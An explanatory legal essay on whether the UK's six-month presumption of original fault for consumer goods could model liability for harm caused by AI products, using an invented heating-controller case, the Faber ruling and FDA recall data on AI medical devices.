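# The UK six-month fault presumption for consumer goods as a model for AI liability

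## What must be proved after an AI system causes harm

Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, if a fault appears in consumer goods within six months of delivery, a court presumes it was there on delivery unless the retailer proves otherwise. The buyer of a kettle that fails in its fourth month does not have to show when the fault arose. Someone harmed by an AI system can face a similar but larger difficulty. The system may leave a full record of its commands but no usable explanation of why it issued them, so the person may struggle to prove that it was faulty, let alone when the fault arose. A time-limited presumption like the six-month rule might help, but how much depends on what people must already prove, and against whom.

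### Burden of proof and presumptions

In a civil claim, the claimant (the person suing) normally bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to prove each disputed fact that the claim needs. The standard is the balance of probabilities, which means that the judge must find the fact more likely than not. If the judge puts the likelihood at 51%, the fact counts as true and the claimant ordinarily recovers the whole loss, not 51% of it. At exactly 50%, the claimant recovers nothing. So whoever bears the burden loses when the evidence is evenly balanced or when nobody can find out what happened.

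Parliament sometimes requires the defendant to prove a particular fact. Under the Consumer Rights Act, a trader who argues that a buyer was acting for business purposes must prove it, and the buyer does not have to prove anything on that point first.

Under a rebuttable presumption, once the claimant proves one set of facts, the court must treat a further fact as true unless the opponent disproves it. Without the presumption, a judge could infer that further fact from the evidence but would not have to. If the evidence on the presumed fact is evenly balanced, the opponent loses on that fact. A claimant who cannot prove the first set of facts gets no benefit from the presumption, and the burden of proof on all other facts stays the same.

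### Three questions

A claim over harm from a product can fail if the claimant cannot prove that the product was faulty, that the fault was present at supply, or that the fault caused the harm. A presumption may cover one of these and leave the claimant to prove the other two, so it matters which one it covers.

Fault here means a flaw in the product, although lawyers also use the word for a person's carelessness. The statutes use different terms for flaws, and these terms differ in meaning. A claim under consumer contract law requires non-conformity, which is a failure of goods or digital content to meet the contract, for example on quality or description. A product liability claim requires a defect, which is a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect. A thermostat whose display goes blank does not conform to the contract, but it may be safe and therefore not defective.

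An invented case shows how the questions differ. A household buys a heating controller from a retailer. A developer's AI model runs the controller, and the developer updates the model twice after delivery. In the fifth month, the controller shuts the heating off on a freezing night. Pipes burst, and the water does £12,000 of damage in the home and £3,000 in a neighbour's flat. The logs record the shut-off command but not the reason for it.

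On the first question, the model may have malfunctioned, or it may have responded correctly to a bad reading from somebody else's sensor or to a setting the household had chosen and forgotten. If the model had a fault, it may have been there on delivery or have been introduced by either update. The third question looks easier because the logs rule out a power cut. The controller turned the heating off, the house froze and the pipes burst. Even so, a defendant could argue that the pipes were badly insulated and would have burst that night anyway.

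### Contract with the seller

UK law offers three main routes to compensation. The most direct one for the household is its contract with the retailer. Under the Consumer Rights Act, every consumer contract for goods includes a term that their quality is satisfactory. Quality includes safety and durability, and it must meet the standard that a reasonable person would consider satisfactory, given the description, the price and other relevant circumstances. Under section 16, goods that contain software do not conform to the contract if their digital content does not, so the household does not have to show whether the fault is in the hardware or the model.

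The claimant also does not have to show that anyone was careless. Solicitors Journal's *Remedies in the Consumer Rights Act 2015* describes the quality term as one of strict liability, and a claim on it as normally more straightforward than an argument about reasonable care. A retailer can be liable for what the developer's code does even if it has never seen that code.

The official notes to the Act list the buyer's statutory remedies: rejecting the goods, having them repaired or replaced, or keeping them at a reduced price. None of these covers the cost of repairing a ceiling, so the household needs damages to recover its £12,000. A buyer can also claim damages for breach of the quality term.

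The main limit of this route is that the Act covers only agreements between a trader and a consumer, meaning an individual acting wholly or mainly outside any trade or profession. The neighbour bought nothing from the retailer, so has no contract to sue on. The household can sue only the business it dealt with, and not the developer unless they have a separate agreement.

### Negligence

A negligence claim needs no contract, but the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. The neighbour could bring this claim against the developer, whoever installed the controller, or the household itself if, for example, it had ignored a warning. The claimant has to prove carelessness, so a fault in the model is not enough if reasonable testing would have missed it. The date of supply matters less than it does in contract,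 because a developer can be careless in an update as well as in the original design.

The fullest account of how these principles apply to AI is Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), a 130-page legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The Taskforce is an industry-led body, backed by the Ministry of Justice, that publishes statements on how English law treats new technology. This one covers harm that nobody set out to cause. It has only persuasive weight. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that it does not bind the courts and that very few AI cases have reached them.

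The Taskforce defined AI as autonomous technology. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce identified three features that create legal uncertainty: an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited user control. The heating controller has all three. The Taskforce nonetheless found "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not apply to such systems.

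Who is liable for harm caused by AI depends on their place in the supply chain. Tom Whittaker, a solicitor who sat on the Taskforce's expert group, sets out its conclusions in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. A careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other firms build on, is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others did not test enough. No one can be vicariously liable for an AI system, as an employer is for an employee, because the system is not a legal person.

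Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports a Taskforce example about software that misreads medical scans. The developer may owe a duty of care if it knew or should have known that errors were likely to occur, to be hard for radiologists to detect, and to cause harm. The heating developer seems at least as likely to owe one. Its model does one job, frozen pipes are an obvious result of doing it badly, and a sleeping household cannot check a command sent at night. The updates may also count against the developer, because A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that a developer that keeps sending out safety updates is more likely to have assumed a duty of care.

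The neighbour could probably establish a duty of care but would find it harder to prove a breach. Discussing the January 2026 draft, HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* said that it is difficult to judge whether a developer took reasonable care over behaviour that the software developed autonomously. The log records the command but not the reason for it, so the neighbour cannot easily identify anything the developer should have done differently. If nobody was careless and strict liability does not apply, the loss stays with the person who suffered it. The Taskforce accepted this consequence in a passage quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

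The usual test for causation is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and the Taskforce saw no particular difficulty in applying it to AI. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) was less sure. In its response to the draft, it asked for more on cases where an AI error causes harm without obvious human fault, for instance through flawed training data or an unpredictable decision pathway. The final version covers the subject more fully. Whittaker and Mills & Reeve both explain that a court might ask whether the defendant materially contributed to the damage, even if its conduct alone was not a "but for" cause. A court might also use the exception from *Fairchild*, an asbestos case, under which materially increasing the risk of harm can be enough.

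Both alternatives make the third question easier to answer, but in the heating case the neighbour can already come closest to answering that one. Neither helps to show that the model had a fault or that the developer was careless. The Taskforce's confidence in English law is reasonable as a view about which rules apply, but it is much less reassuring for a claimant who lacks the evidence to satisfy them.

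### Strict liability under the 1987 Act

Under the third route, a claimant needs neither a contract nor proof of carelessness. Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes certain businesses liable when a product defect wholly or partly causes damage. A product is defective if its safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's marketing, its instructions and warnings, its reasonably expected uses, and when the producer supplied it.

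The claimant can sue the manufacturer, a business that presented itself as the producer by putting its name on the product, or a business that imported the product into the UK to supply it. A retailer is liable under the Act only if the claimant asks it to identify one of those businesses and, within a reasonable time, it neither does so nor names its own supplier. If several businesses are liable, each is liable for the whole loss. A contract term or notice cannot exclude this liability, so a disclaimer in the developer's terms of use would not protect the developer. However, a business has a defence if it shows that the defect was not there when it supplied the product.

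The Act covers death, personal injury and damage to property, including land. The property must be of a kind ordinarily meant for private use, and the person who suffers the loss must mainly use it that way. The Act does not cover property damage of £275 or less, or the product itself. The household could therefore claim its £12,000 but not the price of the controller. The neighbour could claim £3,000 as an owner-occupier, but a landlord who let the flat out would probably fail the private-use test.

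A larger uncertainty is whether the Act covers software. It defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including components. According to Whittaker, the Taskforce concluded that a purely software AI system is unlikely to count as goods, so strict liability currently applies only where the AI is part of something tangible. SCL likewise reports that pure software and most standalone AI services remain outside the regime for now. The Taskforce left the question open and pointed to a review by the Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) included the question of whether "product" should cover downloaded software. On its product liability project page, the Commission now provisionally proposes that it should, along with a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases of exceptional evidential difficulty.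 Consultation closes on 14 January 2027.

The heating controller is a physical object, so a claim against its manufacturer can proceed under the Act as it stands. If the developer also made the controller, it can be sued as the manufacturer. If another firm made the controller, the claim against the developer depends on whether a model can count as a component even though it might not count as goods on its own. If the household had instead paid for the same model as a phone app to run its existing boiler, it could still sue the seller in contract, because the Consumer Rights Act covers digital content. In that case the neighbour, with the same £3,000 of damage, could probably sue only in negligence.

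## How the UK six-month rule works

The household with the burst pipes can sue the retailer without proving carelessness, but it still has to show that the controller was already faulty on delivery. The six-month rule can remove that burden, but only for some remedies. The rule is in sections 19(14) and 19(15) of the Consumer Rights Act, and section 42 has a near-identical pair of subsections for digital content.

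### What the court presumes

Under subsection (14), goods that fail to conform to the contract at any time in the six months beginning with the day of delivery "must be taken not to have conformed to it on that day". For a controller delivered on 1 March, the period runs to the end of 31 August. The court must apply this presumption unless one of the two exceptions in subsection (15) applies.

The buyer first has to prove that the goods failed to conform within the six months. According to business guidance hosted by Highland Council, the reversed burden covers only whether the fault was already there at delivery. In a claim for harm, the buyer must also prove that the fault caused it.

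Many faults are easy to prove. The same guidance gives the example of a toaster that will not turn on the first time the buyer tries it. If goods stop working much sooner than expected and nobody has misused them, the failure may be proof enough, and most buyers will not need an expert. Disputes are more likely when the goods work but the parties disagree about the standard they should meet. A buyer might complain that an antique chair is badly scratched, and the dealer might reply that antique chairs usually are. The price and description then help to decide what a reasonable person would have accepted.

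The Act's wording may be slightly more generous to buyers than some summaries of it. Business Companion's *Selling and supplying goods*, a Trading Standards guide for businesses, describes the rule as covering defects discovered within six months. But subsection (14) depends on when the goods failed to conform and does not mention discovery. Suppose the household checked the logs in the eighth month and found that the controller had failed to act on frost warnings since the fifth. The household could argue that the presumption still applied, but the retailer would reply that the EU rule behind the subsection requires the fault to become apparent within six months.

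### When the presumption falls away

Under the first exception, the presumption does not apply if "it is established" that the goods conformed on the day of delivery. The subsection does not specify who must establish this, but the *Consumer Rights Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) place the burden on the trader. For example, a retailer might prove that the controller worked properly until the buyer dropped it in the third month.

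The other exception applies when the presumption is incompatible with the kind of product or with how it falls short. The law professor Chris Willett, in Solicitors Journal, gives the example of food with a use-by date two weeks after purchase. If it has gone off after a month, nobody can sensibly presume it was bad when the shop sold it. Business Companion gives obvious signs of misuse as another example.

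Software makes this exception harder to apply. Trading Standards' *Consumer Rights Act* (2015), a guide to digital content for businesses, describes a computer game that stops working after five months because the buyer has installed a new operating system. The guide treats this as incompatible with a fault on the day of supply, although the buyer might still complain that the game was not durable. The example assumes that the cause is known. If the cause is disputed, the retailer should have to prove it under the first exception, since otherwise it could avoid its burden by calling any later change an incompatibility. A retailer of AI products might argue more broadly that the presumption never suits goods whose software keeps changing, and the Act does not settle whether that is correct.

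A retailer cannot use its terms of sale to remove the presumption. Under section 31 of the Act, a term does not bind the consumer if it restricts "rules of evidence or procedure" relating to the retailer's liability for quality. Section 47 gives buyers of digital content the same protection.

### What changes after six months

People often mistakenly think the rule makes a retailer liable for faults for only six months. The way consumer guides present the law may encourage this mistake. For example, *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, a guide by the consumer group Which?, sets out a buyer's options by time since purchase, with one stage for the first 30 days and another for the period up to six months.

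A buyer can bring a claim long after the first six months. According to the Explanatory Notes, the limit is six years from the breach of contract in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and five in Scotland. Business Companion describes the Scottish limit differently, as five years from discovery of the fault and no more than ten from purchase. These limits do not mean that every product must last for years. The Notes give the example of a very cheap kettle that stops working fully after four years. The buyer would be in time to sue but might lose, because a reasonable person might not expect such a kettle to last that long.

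After six months, the burden of proving whether the fault was there at delivery moves from the trader to the buyer. Which? advises that the buyer may need an expert report or evidence of similar problems across the product range. Proof of a hidden defect is enough, and a judge can infer one from the failure itself. In an example from the guidance hosted by Highland Council, a button on a computer mouse fails after several months of normal use, and the buyer argues that it should have lasted much longer. The trader tests the mouse and finds a hidden defect. A buyer whose mouse fails in the eighth month can make a similar argument, but the court does not have to accept it.

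The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose two identical controllers develop the same fault, one in the fifth month and the other in the eighth, and an engineer cannot tell whether either fault was original. The law would presume that the first fault was original, but the second buyer would lose on that point for lack of proof.

### Which remedies the presumption covers

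The cross-references at the start of subsection (14), which most summaries leave out, limit the presumption to four remedies: repair, replacement, a price reduction (of up to the full price) and the final right to reject, under which the buyer returns the goods for a refund. A buyer can normally use the last two only if one repair or replacement has failed, if neither was possible, or if the retailer took too long or caused significant inconvenience.

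The presumption does not apply to the short-term right to reject, under which a buyer can return faulty goods within 30 days for a full refund. A buyer who uses that right must prove that the fault was there on delivery. If a controller fails in its second week, for example, the buyer can rely on the presumption to demand a repair but not a refund. Business Companion suggests that this matters little in practice, because it is usually clear so early on whether the buyer has damaged the goods. That seems less certain for software, since misuse may leave no visible mark. The buyer can still get a refund later through the final right to reject if one repair fails, and in the first six months the retailer cannot deduct anything for use unless the goods are a motor vehicle.

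The list also omits damages, which subsections (9) to (11) cover separately, and this omission matters far more for AI. Guidance hosted by Highland Council confirms that consumers who use remedies outside the presumption still bear the burden of proof.

| Claim | Who must prove that a fault exists | Who bears the burden on whether it was there at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day right to reject | Buyer | Buyer |
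| Repair, replacement, price reduction or final rejection, for a fault within six months | Buyer | Retailer |
| The same four remedies, for a later fault | Buyer | Buyer |
| Damages, at any time | Buyer | Buyer |

Damages are the remedy for harm caused by a faulty product. The Explanatory Notes give the example of a washing machine that ruins clothes, and Business Companion adds personal injury. The presumption would help the owner get the machine repaired, but not recover the value of the clothes. In the claim for the clothes, a judge could still infer from the early breakdown that the machine was faulty from the start, but would not have to.

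The buyer's claim is for breach of contract, so the presumption applies only against the retailer, not the manufacturer, although the retailer may have its own claim against its supplier. If the buyer paid by credit card and the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000, the card provider is also liable for the retailer's breach.

Many software buyers make a separate agreement with the developer by ticking a box to accept a licence. According to the Act's official notes on digital content, this probably does not give them the same rights against the developer if they paid the developer nothing directly. An AI company that sells subscriptions to the public, however, is both the developer and the trader.

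### The EU origin of the rule

The rule comes from Article 5(3) of Directive 1999/44/EC, an EU law on consumer sales. That article required courts to presume that a lack of conformity had existed at delivery if it became apparent within six months, subject to the same two exceptions. The UK implemented the directive through regulations made in 2002, which added section 48A to the Sale of Goods Act 1979. The Explanatory Notes list subsections (3) and (4) of that section as the counterparts of today's rule. The 2015 Act extended the rule to more types of contract, including hire purchase and the supply of digital content. EU law has since lengthened the period to at least a year, and in Irish law it is 12 months.

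This history probably explains why the presumption does not cover damages. The directive dealt with repair, replacement, price reduction and cancellation of the contract, and left compensation for other losses to national law. The UK kept the presumption within the same limits.

### A burnt car and missing evidence

In *Froukje Faber v Autobedrijf Hazet Ochten BV* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union gave the fullest judicial account of what each side must prove. Faber bought a used car from the Hazet garage in the Netherlands in May 2008. Just under four months later, it caught fire while she was driving and was destroyed. A breakdown lorry took the wreck to the garage and then, at the garage's request, to a scrapyard.

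Early in 2009 Faber told the garage that she was waiting for the police report on the fire, but the police then told her that they had no technical report. The scrapyard disposed of the car in May 2009, and the garage knew beforehand. When Faber hired specialists in July to find the cause of the fire, they had nothing left to examine. She claimed €10,828.55 for the car and the belongings she lost in it.

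A Dutch court rejected Faber's claim because she had complained to the garage too late under a Dutch notice rule that has no equivalent in the UK Act. On appeal, she argued that firefighters and police at the scene had spoken of a technical fault. The appeal court then asked the Court of Justice whether a buyer in her position had to identify the defect that made the car burn or only show that the car had not worked properly.

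The Court of Justice held that the buyer must prove that the goods do not conform to the contract, for instance because they are unfit for their normal purpose, and that the problem became physically apparent within six months of delivery. The buyer does not have to prove what caused the problem or that its origin is attributable to the seller. Once the buyer has proved the lack of conformity and when it appeared, the seller can defeat the presumption only by proving that the cause or origin of the problem arose after delivery.

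The Court relied on the European Commission's original reasons for the rule. The Commission had said that proving a fault existed at delivery was "well-nigh impossible for consumers", and that a professional seller could generally prove the opposite far more easily. It had also reasoned that a fault appearing so early probably existed "in embryonic form" at delivery.

The judgment left the outcome to the Dutch court, which still had to determine whether Faber had bought the car as a consumer and whether the car had failed to conform. She could argue that a car that catches fire on the road is unfit for its purpose. The garage could reply that a dropped cigarette can set fire to a car that has no fault. With the wreck gone, Faber might be unable to prove that the car was faulty at all. If she did prove it, the garage bore the risk that nobody could find out when the fault arose.

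For AI, this division of risk is the most useful part of the case, because a buyer can prove that a product failed without explaining how. If a robot lawnmower drove into a pond, its buyer would not have to identify which part of its model produced the route. However, the presumption would only help a UK buyer in Faber's position recover up to the full price of the car, not the value of the belongings inside.

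*Faber* still matters in the UK because the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 requires most UK courts to follow Court of Justice rulings from before the end of 2020 when they interpret domestic law that came from the EU. The Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal and some other senior courts may depart from those rulings. UK courts also stopped applying the general principles of EU law at the start of 2024, which weakens the part of *Faber* that required judges to check on their own initiative whether a buyer was a consumer. The ruling on what each side must prove is more secure because it rests on the text of Article 5(3), which the UK rule closely follows. A county court hearing a claim over a faulty AI product should therefore apply that ruling.

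### Where AI products fit

The Act does not mention AI, so the buyer's position depends on whether the seller supplied goods, digital content or a service. If the AI is built into a physical product, section 16 applies, and a fault in the software counts as a fault in the goods. The official notes give the example of a washing machine that relies on software for its programming. The buyer of a robot vacuum cleaner with faulty software can therefore use all the remedies for goods, and the six-month presumption covers the same four remedies as for other goods.

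Software sold on its own is digital content, which means data produced and supplied in digital form. The quality terms apply only if the consumer pays money for it, or if it comes with something the consumer paid for and is not generally available for free. Providing personal data in exchange does not count as payment, so someone who uses a free chatbot cannot rely on these terms or the presumption.

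Section 42 contains the presumption for paid digital content, and its six months begin on the day of supply. The presumption applies to repair, replacement and price reduction but, again, not to damages. A buyer cannot reject digital content because, according to the notes, there is no meaningful way to return it.

Section 46 provides a separate remedy if digital content, even free content, damages the consumer's device or other digital content. The consumer must prove both that the content caused the damage and that reasonable care and skill would have prevented it. The Trading Standards guide gives the example of a photo-organising app that deletes photos. According to the same guide, the trader has no legal duty to investigate a complaint made without evidence, and the compensation does not cover consequential losses. A buyer of paid content can avoid having to prove a lack of reasonable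 care and skill by claiming damages for unsatisfactory quality instead.

For services, section 49 requires the trader to use reasonable care and skill. The consumer can ask the trader to perform the service again or, in some cases, to reduce the price. But the Act has no six-month presumption for services. If an accountant uses AI to prepare a tax return and the return is wrong, the client has to prove that the accountant was careless as well as that there was an error.

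A paid chatbot subscription is harder to classify. The strongest argument for treating it as digital content comes from section 39, which covers a "processing facility" that receives digital content from the consumer and sends digital content back. A chatbot works in much the same way, and section 39 applies the quality terms to everything the facility transmits. The notes also confirm that software running mainly on remote servers can count as digital content, because some of it always reaches the customer's device.

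The argument for treating an AI product as a service is that the customer is paying for work, such as research or advice, and the on-screen text is only the means of delivery. Trading Standards draws a similar line in banking, where it treats online banking as a service but a banking app that the customer has paid for separately as digital content. A chatbot that answers questions is probably digital content, while an AI agent that books travel or manages accounts looks more like a service. A single contract can include both, and each part then has its own rules.

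Even if a chatbot is digital content, the presumption may do little to help a customer who receives a wrong answer, because nobody disputes that the answer was already wrong when it was supplied. The difficulty is showing that one wrong answer makes the product unsatisfactory. According to the notes, complex software often has some bugs on release, and a reasonable person might not expect it to be free of minor defects. The quality term also does not cover a problem that the trader specifically pointed out to the customer before the contract. A provider would probably rely on its warnings that the chatbot makes mistakes, but a general warning may not be specific enough to cover a serious error.

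### The heating controller

The controller is a physical product with software inside, so the household can rely on section 16 and the presumption for goods. The household can easily prove that the shut-off happened in the fifth month. To prove non-conformity, it would argue that a reasonable person would not be satisfied with a controller that turns off the heating on a freezing night. Under *Faber*, it does not have to explain why the model issued the command.

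The retailer's best response is to deny any fault. It might say that the controller reacted correctly to a bad reading from another company's sensor. If the court agrees, the controller conformed to the contract and the presumption never applies. The household could answer that a satisfactory controller would protect the pipes from frost whatever one sensor reported, so the shut-off itself shows that the product fell short. The household has the burden of proof on this issue, so it loses if the court cannot decide.

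If the household does prove a fault, the retailer has to prove that the controller conformed to the contract on delivery, which is harder without an explanation in the logs. The retailer might try to show that one of the two updates introduced the fault, but that may not defeat the claim, because section 40 also applies the quality terms to modified digital content.

Suppose the controller cost £200. The presumption would help the household get it repaired or replaced, or eventually get its money back. But the presumption doesn't apply to a claim for damages, which the household needs to recover the £12,000 of water damage. It would have to prove that the controller was faulty on delivery or that an update put the retailer in breach, that the breach caused the damage, and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. A judge could therefore order the retailer to replace the controller because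 the law presumes an original fault, but dismiss the £12,000 claim in the same case because the household hasn't proved one.

The neighbour has no contract with the retailer, so cannot use the rule at all. The household would be no better off if it had bought the model as a phone app. Section 42 would help it get the app repaired or replaced, or recover some of the price, but the presumption would again not apply to its damages claim. Section 46 would not cover the ceiling, which is neither a device nor digital content.

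## Why early failure suggests an original fault, and whether AI fails that way

If one heating controller fails in its fifth month and an identical one in its eighth, the six-month rule helps only the first buyer. Treating the buyers differently makes sense if early failures are more likely than late ones to come from original faults. This is usually true of kettles and cars, but it is less clear for AI, because a model does not age the way a kettle does.

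### Failure rates over time

A product's failure rate is the share of units still working that fail in a given period. For many products, a graph of this rate over time is shaped like a bathtub. The rate starts high because some units left the factory with a fault, such as a cracked joint, and soon fail. Once these units have failed, the rate falls and stays low for a while, with most failures due to chance. It rises again as the surviving units wear out.

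The presumption relies on the early part of this curve. The failure rate falls there because some units in the batch are weak, and those fail first. A year of normal running is therefore some evidence that a unit was sound to begin with.

To turn this into a probability, let h0(t) be the rate at time t of failures from original faults, and h1(t) the rate of failures from later causes such as wear or misuse. If each failure has a single cause, the chance that a failure at time t came from an original fault is:

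h0(t) / (h0(t) + h1(t))

Suppose that h0 starts at 4% a month and halves every three months, while h1 stays at 0.5% a month. These rates are invented to illustrate how the chance changes.

| Time since delivery | Original faults (h0), per month | Later causes (h1), per month | Chance that a failure came from an original fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| At delivery | 4% | 0.5% | 89% |
| 3 months | 2% | 0.5% | 80% |
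| 6 months | 1% | 0.5% | 67% |
| 9 months | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 12 months | 0.25% | 0.5% | 33% |
| 24 months | 0.02% | 0.5% | 3% |

A judge who knew only these rates and the date of the failure would decide for the buyer if the product failed before nine months and for the retailer if it failed later. A legislator who wanted the fewest wrong results would therefore end the presumption at nine months.

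That date depends heavily on the rates. The two rates would cross at six months if later causes were twice as common, at 1% a month, and at twelve months if they were half as common, at 0.25%. Some manufacturers run their products before sale so that weak units fail in the factory. This lowers h0, so an early failure of one of their products is weaker evidence of an original fault.

A longer presumption would be wrong less often than the last rows of the table suggest, because most failures happen early. On the same figures, original faults cause about four-fifths of failures in the first six months, three-quarters in the first year and three-fifths in the first two years. A two-year presumption would therefore be right about most failures overall, although it would be wrong about most failures in the second year.

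### Why six months, and why a year

The EU legislators who created the rule left little explanation of why they chose six months. The European Commission's *Amended proposal for a European Parliament and Council Directive* (1998), a draft of the original law, contains no reason for the period in its memorandum or recitals (the introductory paragraphs that set out a law's purposes). Hansard's *HC Deb 30 April 1998 vol 311 cc241-2W* (1998) records that when ministers agreed their version that spring, the UK government simply listed the presumption among the new benefits for consumers.

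The Court of Justice's reasons in *Faber*, buyers' difficulty with proof and the embryonic fault, do not determine the length of the six-month period either. A Mondaq note on the case adds that the directive's protection rests on the consumer's weaker bargaining power and lesser knowledge. But a buyer knows no more about the inside of a kettle in the seventh month than in the sixth. Unequal knowledge is a good reason to put the burden on the seller, but it does not explain why the burden should later return to the buyer. The argument about embryonic faults does, because it weakens as time passes.

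Six months looks short even as an estimate of when original faults appear. In 2009 the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales reported on remedies for faulty goods. The Radio, Electrical and Television Retailers' Association told them that most faults appear within the first six to eighteen months of use. The association wanted a shorter time limit on claims, so it had an interest in saying that faults appear early, yet even its range starts at six months, when the presumption ends. The consumer body Consumer Focus agreed that most faults appear fairly early, but said that faults in cars and other complex, long-lived products can take much longer to appear.

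In 2015 the European Commission proposed extending the presumption to two years for goods sold online or otherwise at a distance. According to its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2015)635* (2015), 25 member states then used a six-month period and three had recently chosen longer ones. Consumer organisations mostly wanted two years, and BEUC (2016), the European consumer federation, welcomed the proposal. Businesses wanted to keep six months, as did most of the member states and legal professions that responded.

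The Commission argued that a two-year presumption would match the two years for which sellers were already liable for faults present at delivery, not that original faults take that long to appear. It also expected little extra cost, because only a minority of traders insisted on proof from the consumer at any point in the two years, and traders' behaviour changed little after the sixth month. The second argument works for kettles, where a retailer may prefer to replace the product and keep the customer, but a business facing a £12,000 claim has much more reason to insist on proof.

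The final law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771* (2019), covers sales in shops as well as online. It set the presumption at one year and allowed member states to choose two. The recital on the presumption gives no reason for either length. The recital on the seller's two-year liability does give reasons for that period, namely that most member states already used it and businesses considered it reasonable.

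The directive's exception for goods that naturally deteriorate fits the formula. Cut flowers wilt within days whatever their condition on delivery, so h1 is far higher than h0 almost from the start. But the single period for all other goods, from phones to wardrobes, is a compromise that is easy to remember. Neither six months nor a year is a measured property of goods, so neither period can simply be carried over to AI.

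### A model does not wear out

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that the developer sets by training it. Weights do not wear out like a seal or a bearing. A frozen model, meaning one that nobody updates after supply, handles a given input in its third year just as it did on its first day, apart from any randomness built into how it chooses an output. Any fault in it was therefore there from the start. For the model alone, h1 is zero and the chance that a fault is original is 100%, whenever it appears.

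Early failures separate weak kettles from sound ones because one kettle may have a cracked joint that another lacks. This sorting also doesn't happen with copies of a frozen AI model, which all have the same weights and therefore the same faults. A controller that has run for a year without trouble is no sounder than a new one, and may not have met the input that triggers the fault.

How soon a fault appears depends on what inputs the product receives and on where and how often people use it. A household that bought its controller in April might not have a freezing night until December, the ninth month. If the model had always mishandled hard frost, the household would discover the fault only after the UK's six-month presumption had ended. A neighbour who bought the same controller in October would discover it in time.

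The chance that a random fault has appeared depends more on how many decisions a product has made than on how many months it has been in use. Suppose a fault affects one decision in 10,000, at random. A controller with this fault that makes 20 decisions a day has about a 31% chance of showing it within six months. At 200 decisions a day, the chance is about 97%.

If the controller makes 20 decisions a day in each of 100,000 homes, the fault will occur about 200 times on the first day. A developer that collects failure reports could therefore learn of the fault about eleven months before a typical customer encounters it.

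The rest of the product can still change. Sensors fail, relays stick and owners alter settings, so h1 is not zero for the whole controller. Updates are another possible later cause of failure, and the supplier controls them. In the 2019 directive, the European Union recognised that sellers keep some influence over digital products after delivery, since they or their suppliers can send updates over the internet.

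For a frozen model, it should therefore be easy to show without the presumption that a fault was present at delivery. If version records show that nobody has changed the weights since then, any fault in the model must be an original one. The household would still have to prove that the fault was in the model, and not in a sensor or a setting.

### When manufacturers recall AI medical devices

Some of the most detailed figures on when problems with AI products are discovered come from medical devices, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes lists of both AI-enabled devices and recalls. A recall can mean correcting a device as well as withdrawing it from the market.

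*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter by Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) in JAMA Health Forum, matched 950 devices to recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recall events. Of those events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of FDA clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices the FDA cleared by the same route, 510(k), which does not require prospective testing on people.

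The study also estimated that 96.6% of devices had never had a recall after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. So 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, compared with an average of about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. This decline resembles the early part of the bathtub curve.

The likely causes also suggest original faults. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the 182 events. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Better testing before sale might have caught some of these problems.

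A few troubled products could strongly affect the 43.4% figure, because each recalled device had three events on average. The yearly rates avoid this problem because they count only each device's first recall. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, and had only short follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

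A later study gives a better idea of what a six-month limit would miss. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, a median of 458 days after authorisation, and the middle half of the recalls came between 263 and 1,092 days.

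Only a quarter of the recalls came in the first 263 days, so at least three-quarters came after six months. A one-year period would have covered between a quarter and a half of them, and a two-year period between a half and three-quarters. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, had earlier reported a median of 1.2 years for the same 43 recalls, so their figure is not independent support.

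Ren and colleagues also modelled the recall risk for a typical radiology device with no clinical study or reported safety problem. The estimated chance of a recall was 0.42% after 30 days, 2.47% after 180 days and 4.91% after a year. The increase is almost linear, so the model shows no early peak in the recall rate within the first year. The estimates are very uncertain, and the one-year figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 17%. This type of model also allows the recall rate only to rise throughout, fall throughout or stay level, so it could not have produced a bathtub curve even if the devices followed one.

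Lee and colleagues found a decline from the first year to later years, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict. Neither is good evidence that problems cluster in the first six months.

Recall dates are also a poor guide to how soon after delivery a device failed, which is what matters under the six-month rule. The researchers counted from the day the FDA authorised a device, while the rule counts from delivery to each buyer. A hospital might have bought a device only two weeks before its recall, even if the recall came 458 days after authorisation. The recall itself usually comes some time after the first failures, because somebody has to report them and the manufacturer has to investigate.

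The figures also do not separate AI faults from other faults. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined the two, but only 2.1% of the software-only devices. Some of the recalls may therefore have concerned ordinary mechanical or electrical faults, which do follow the bathtub curve.

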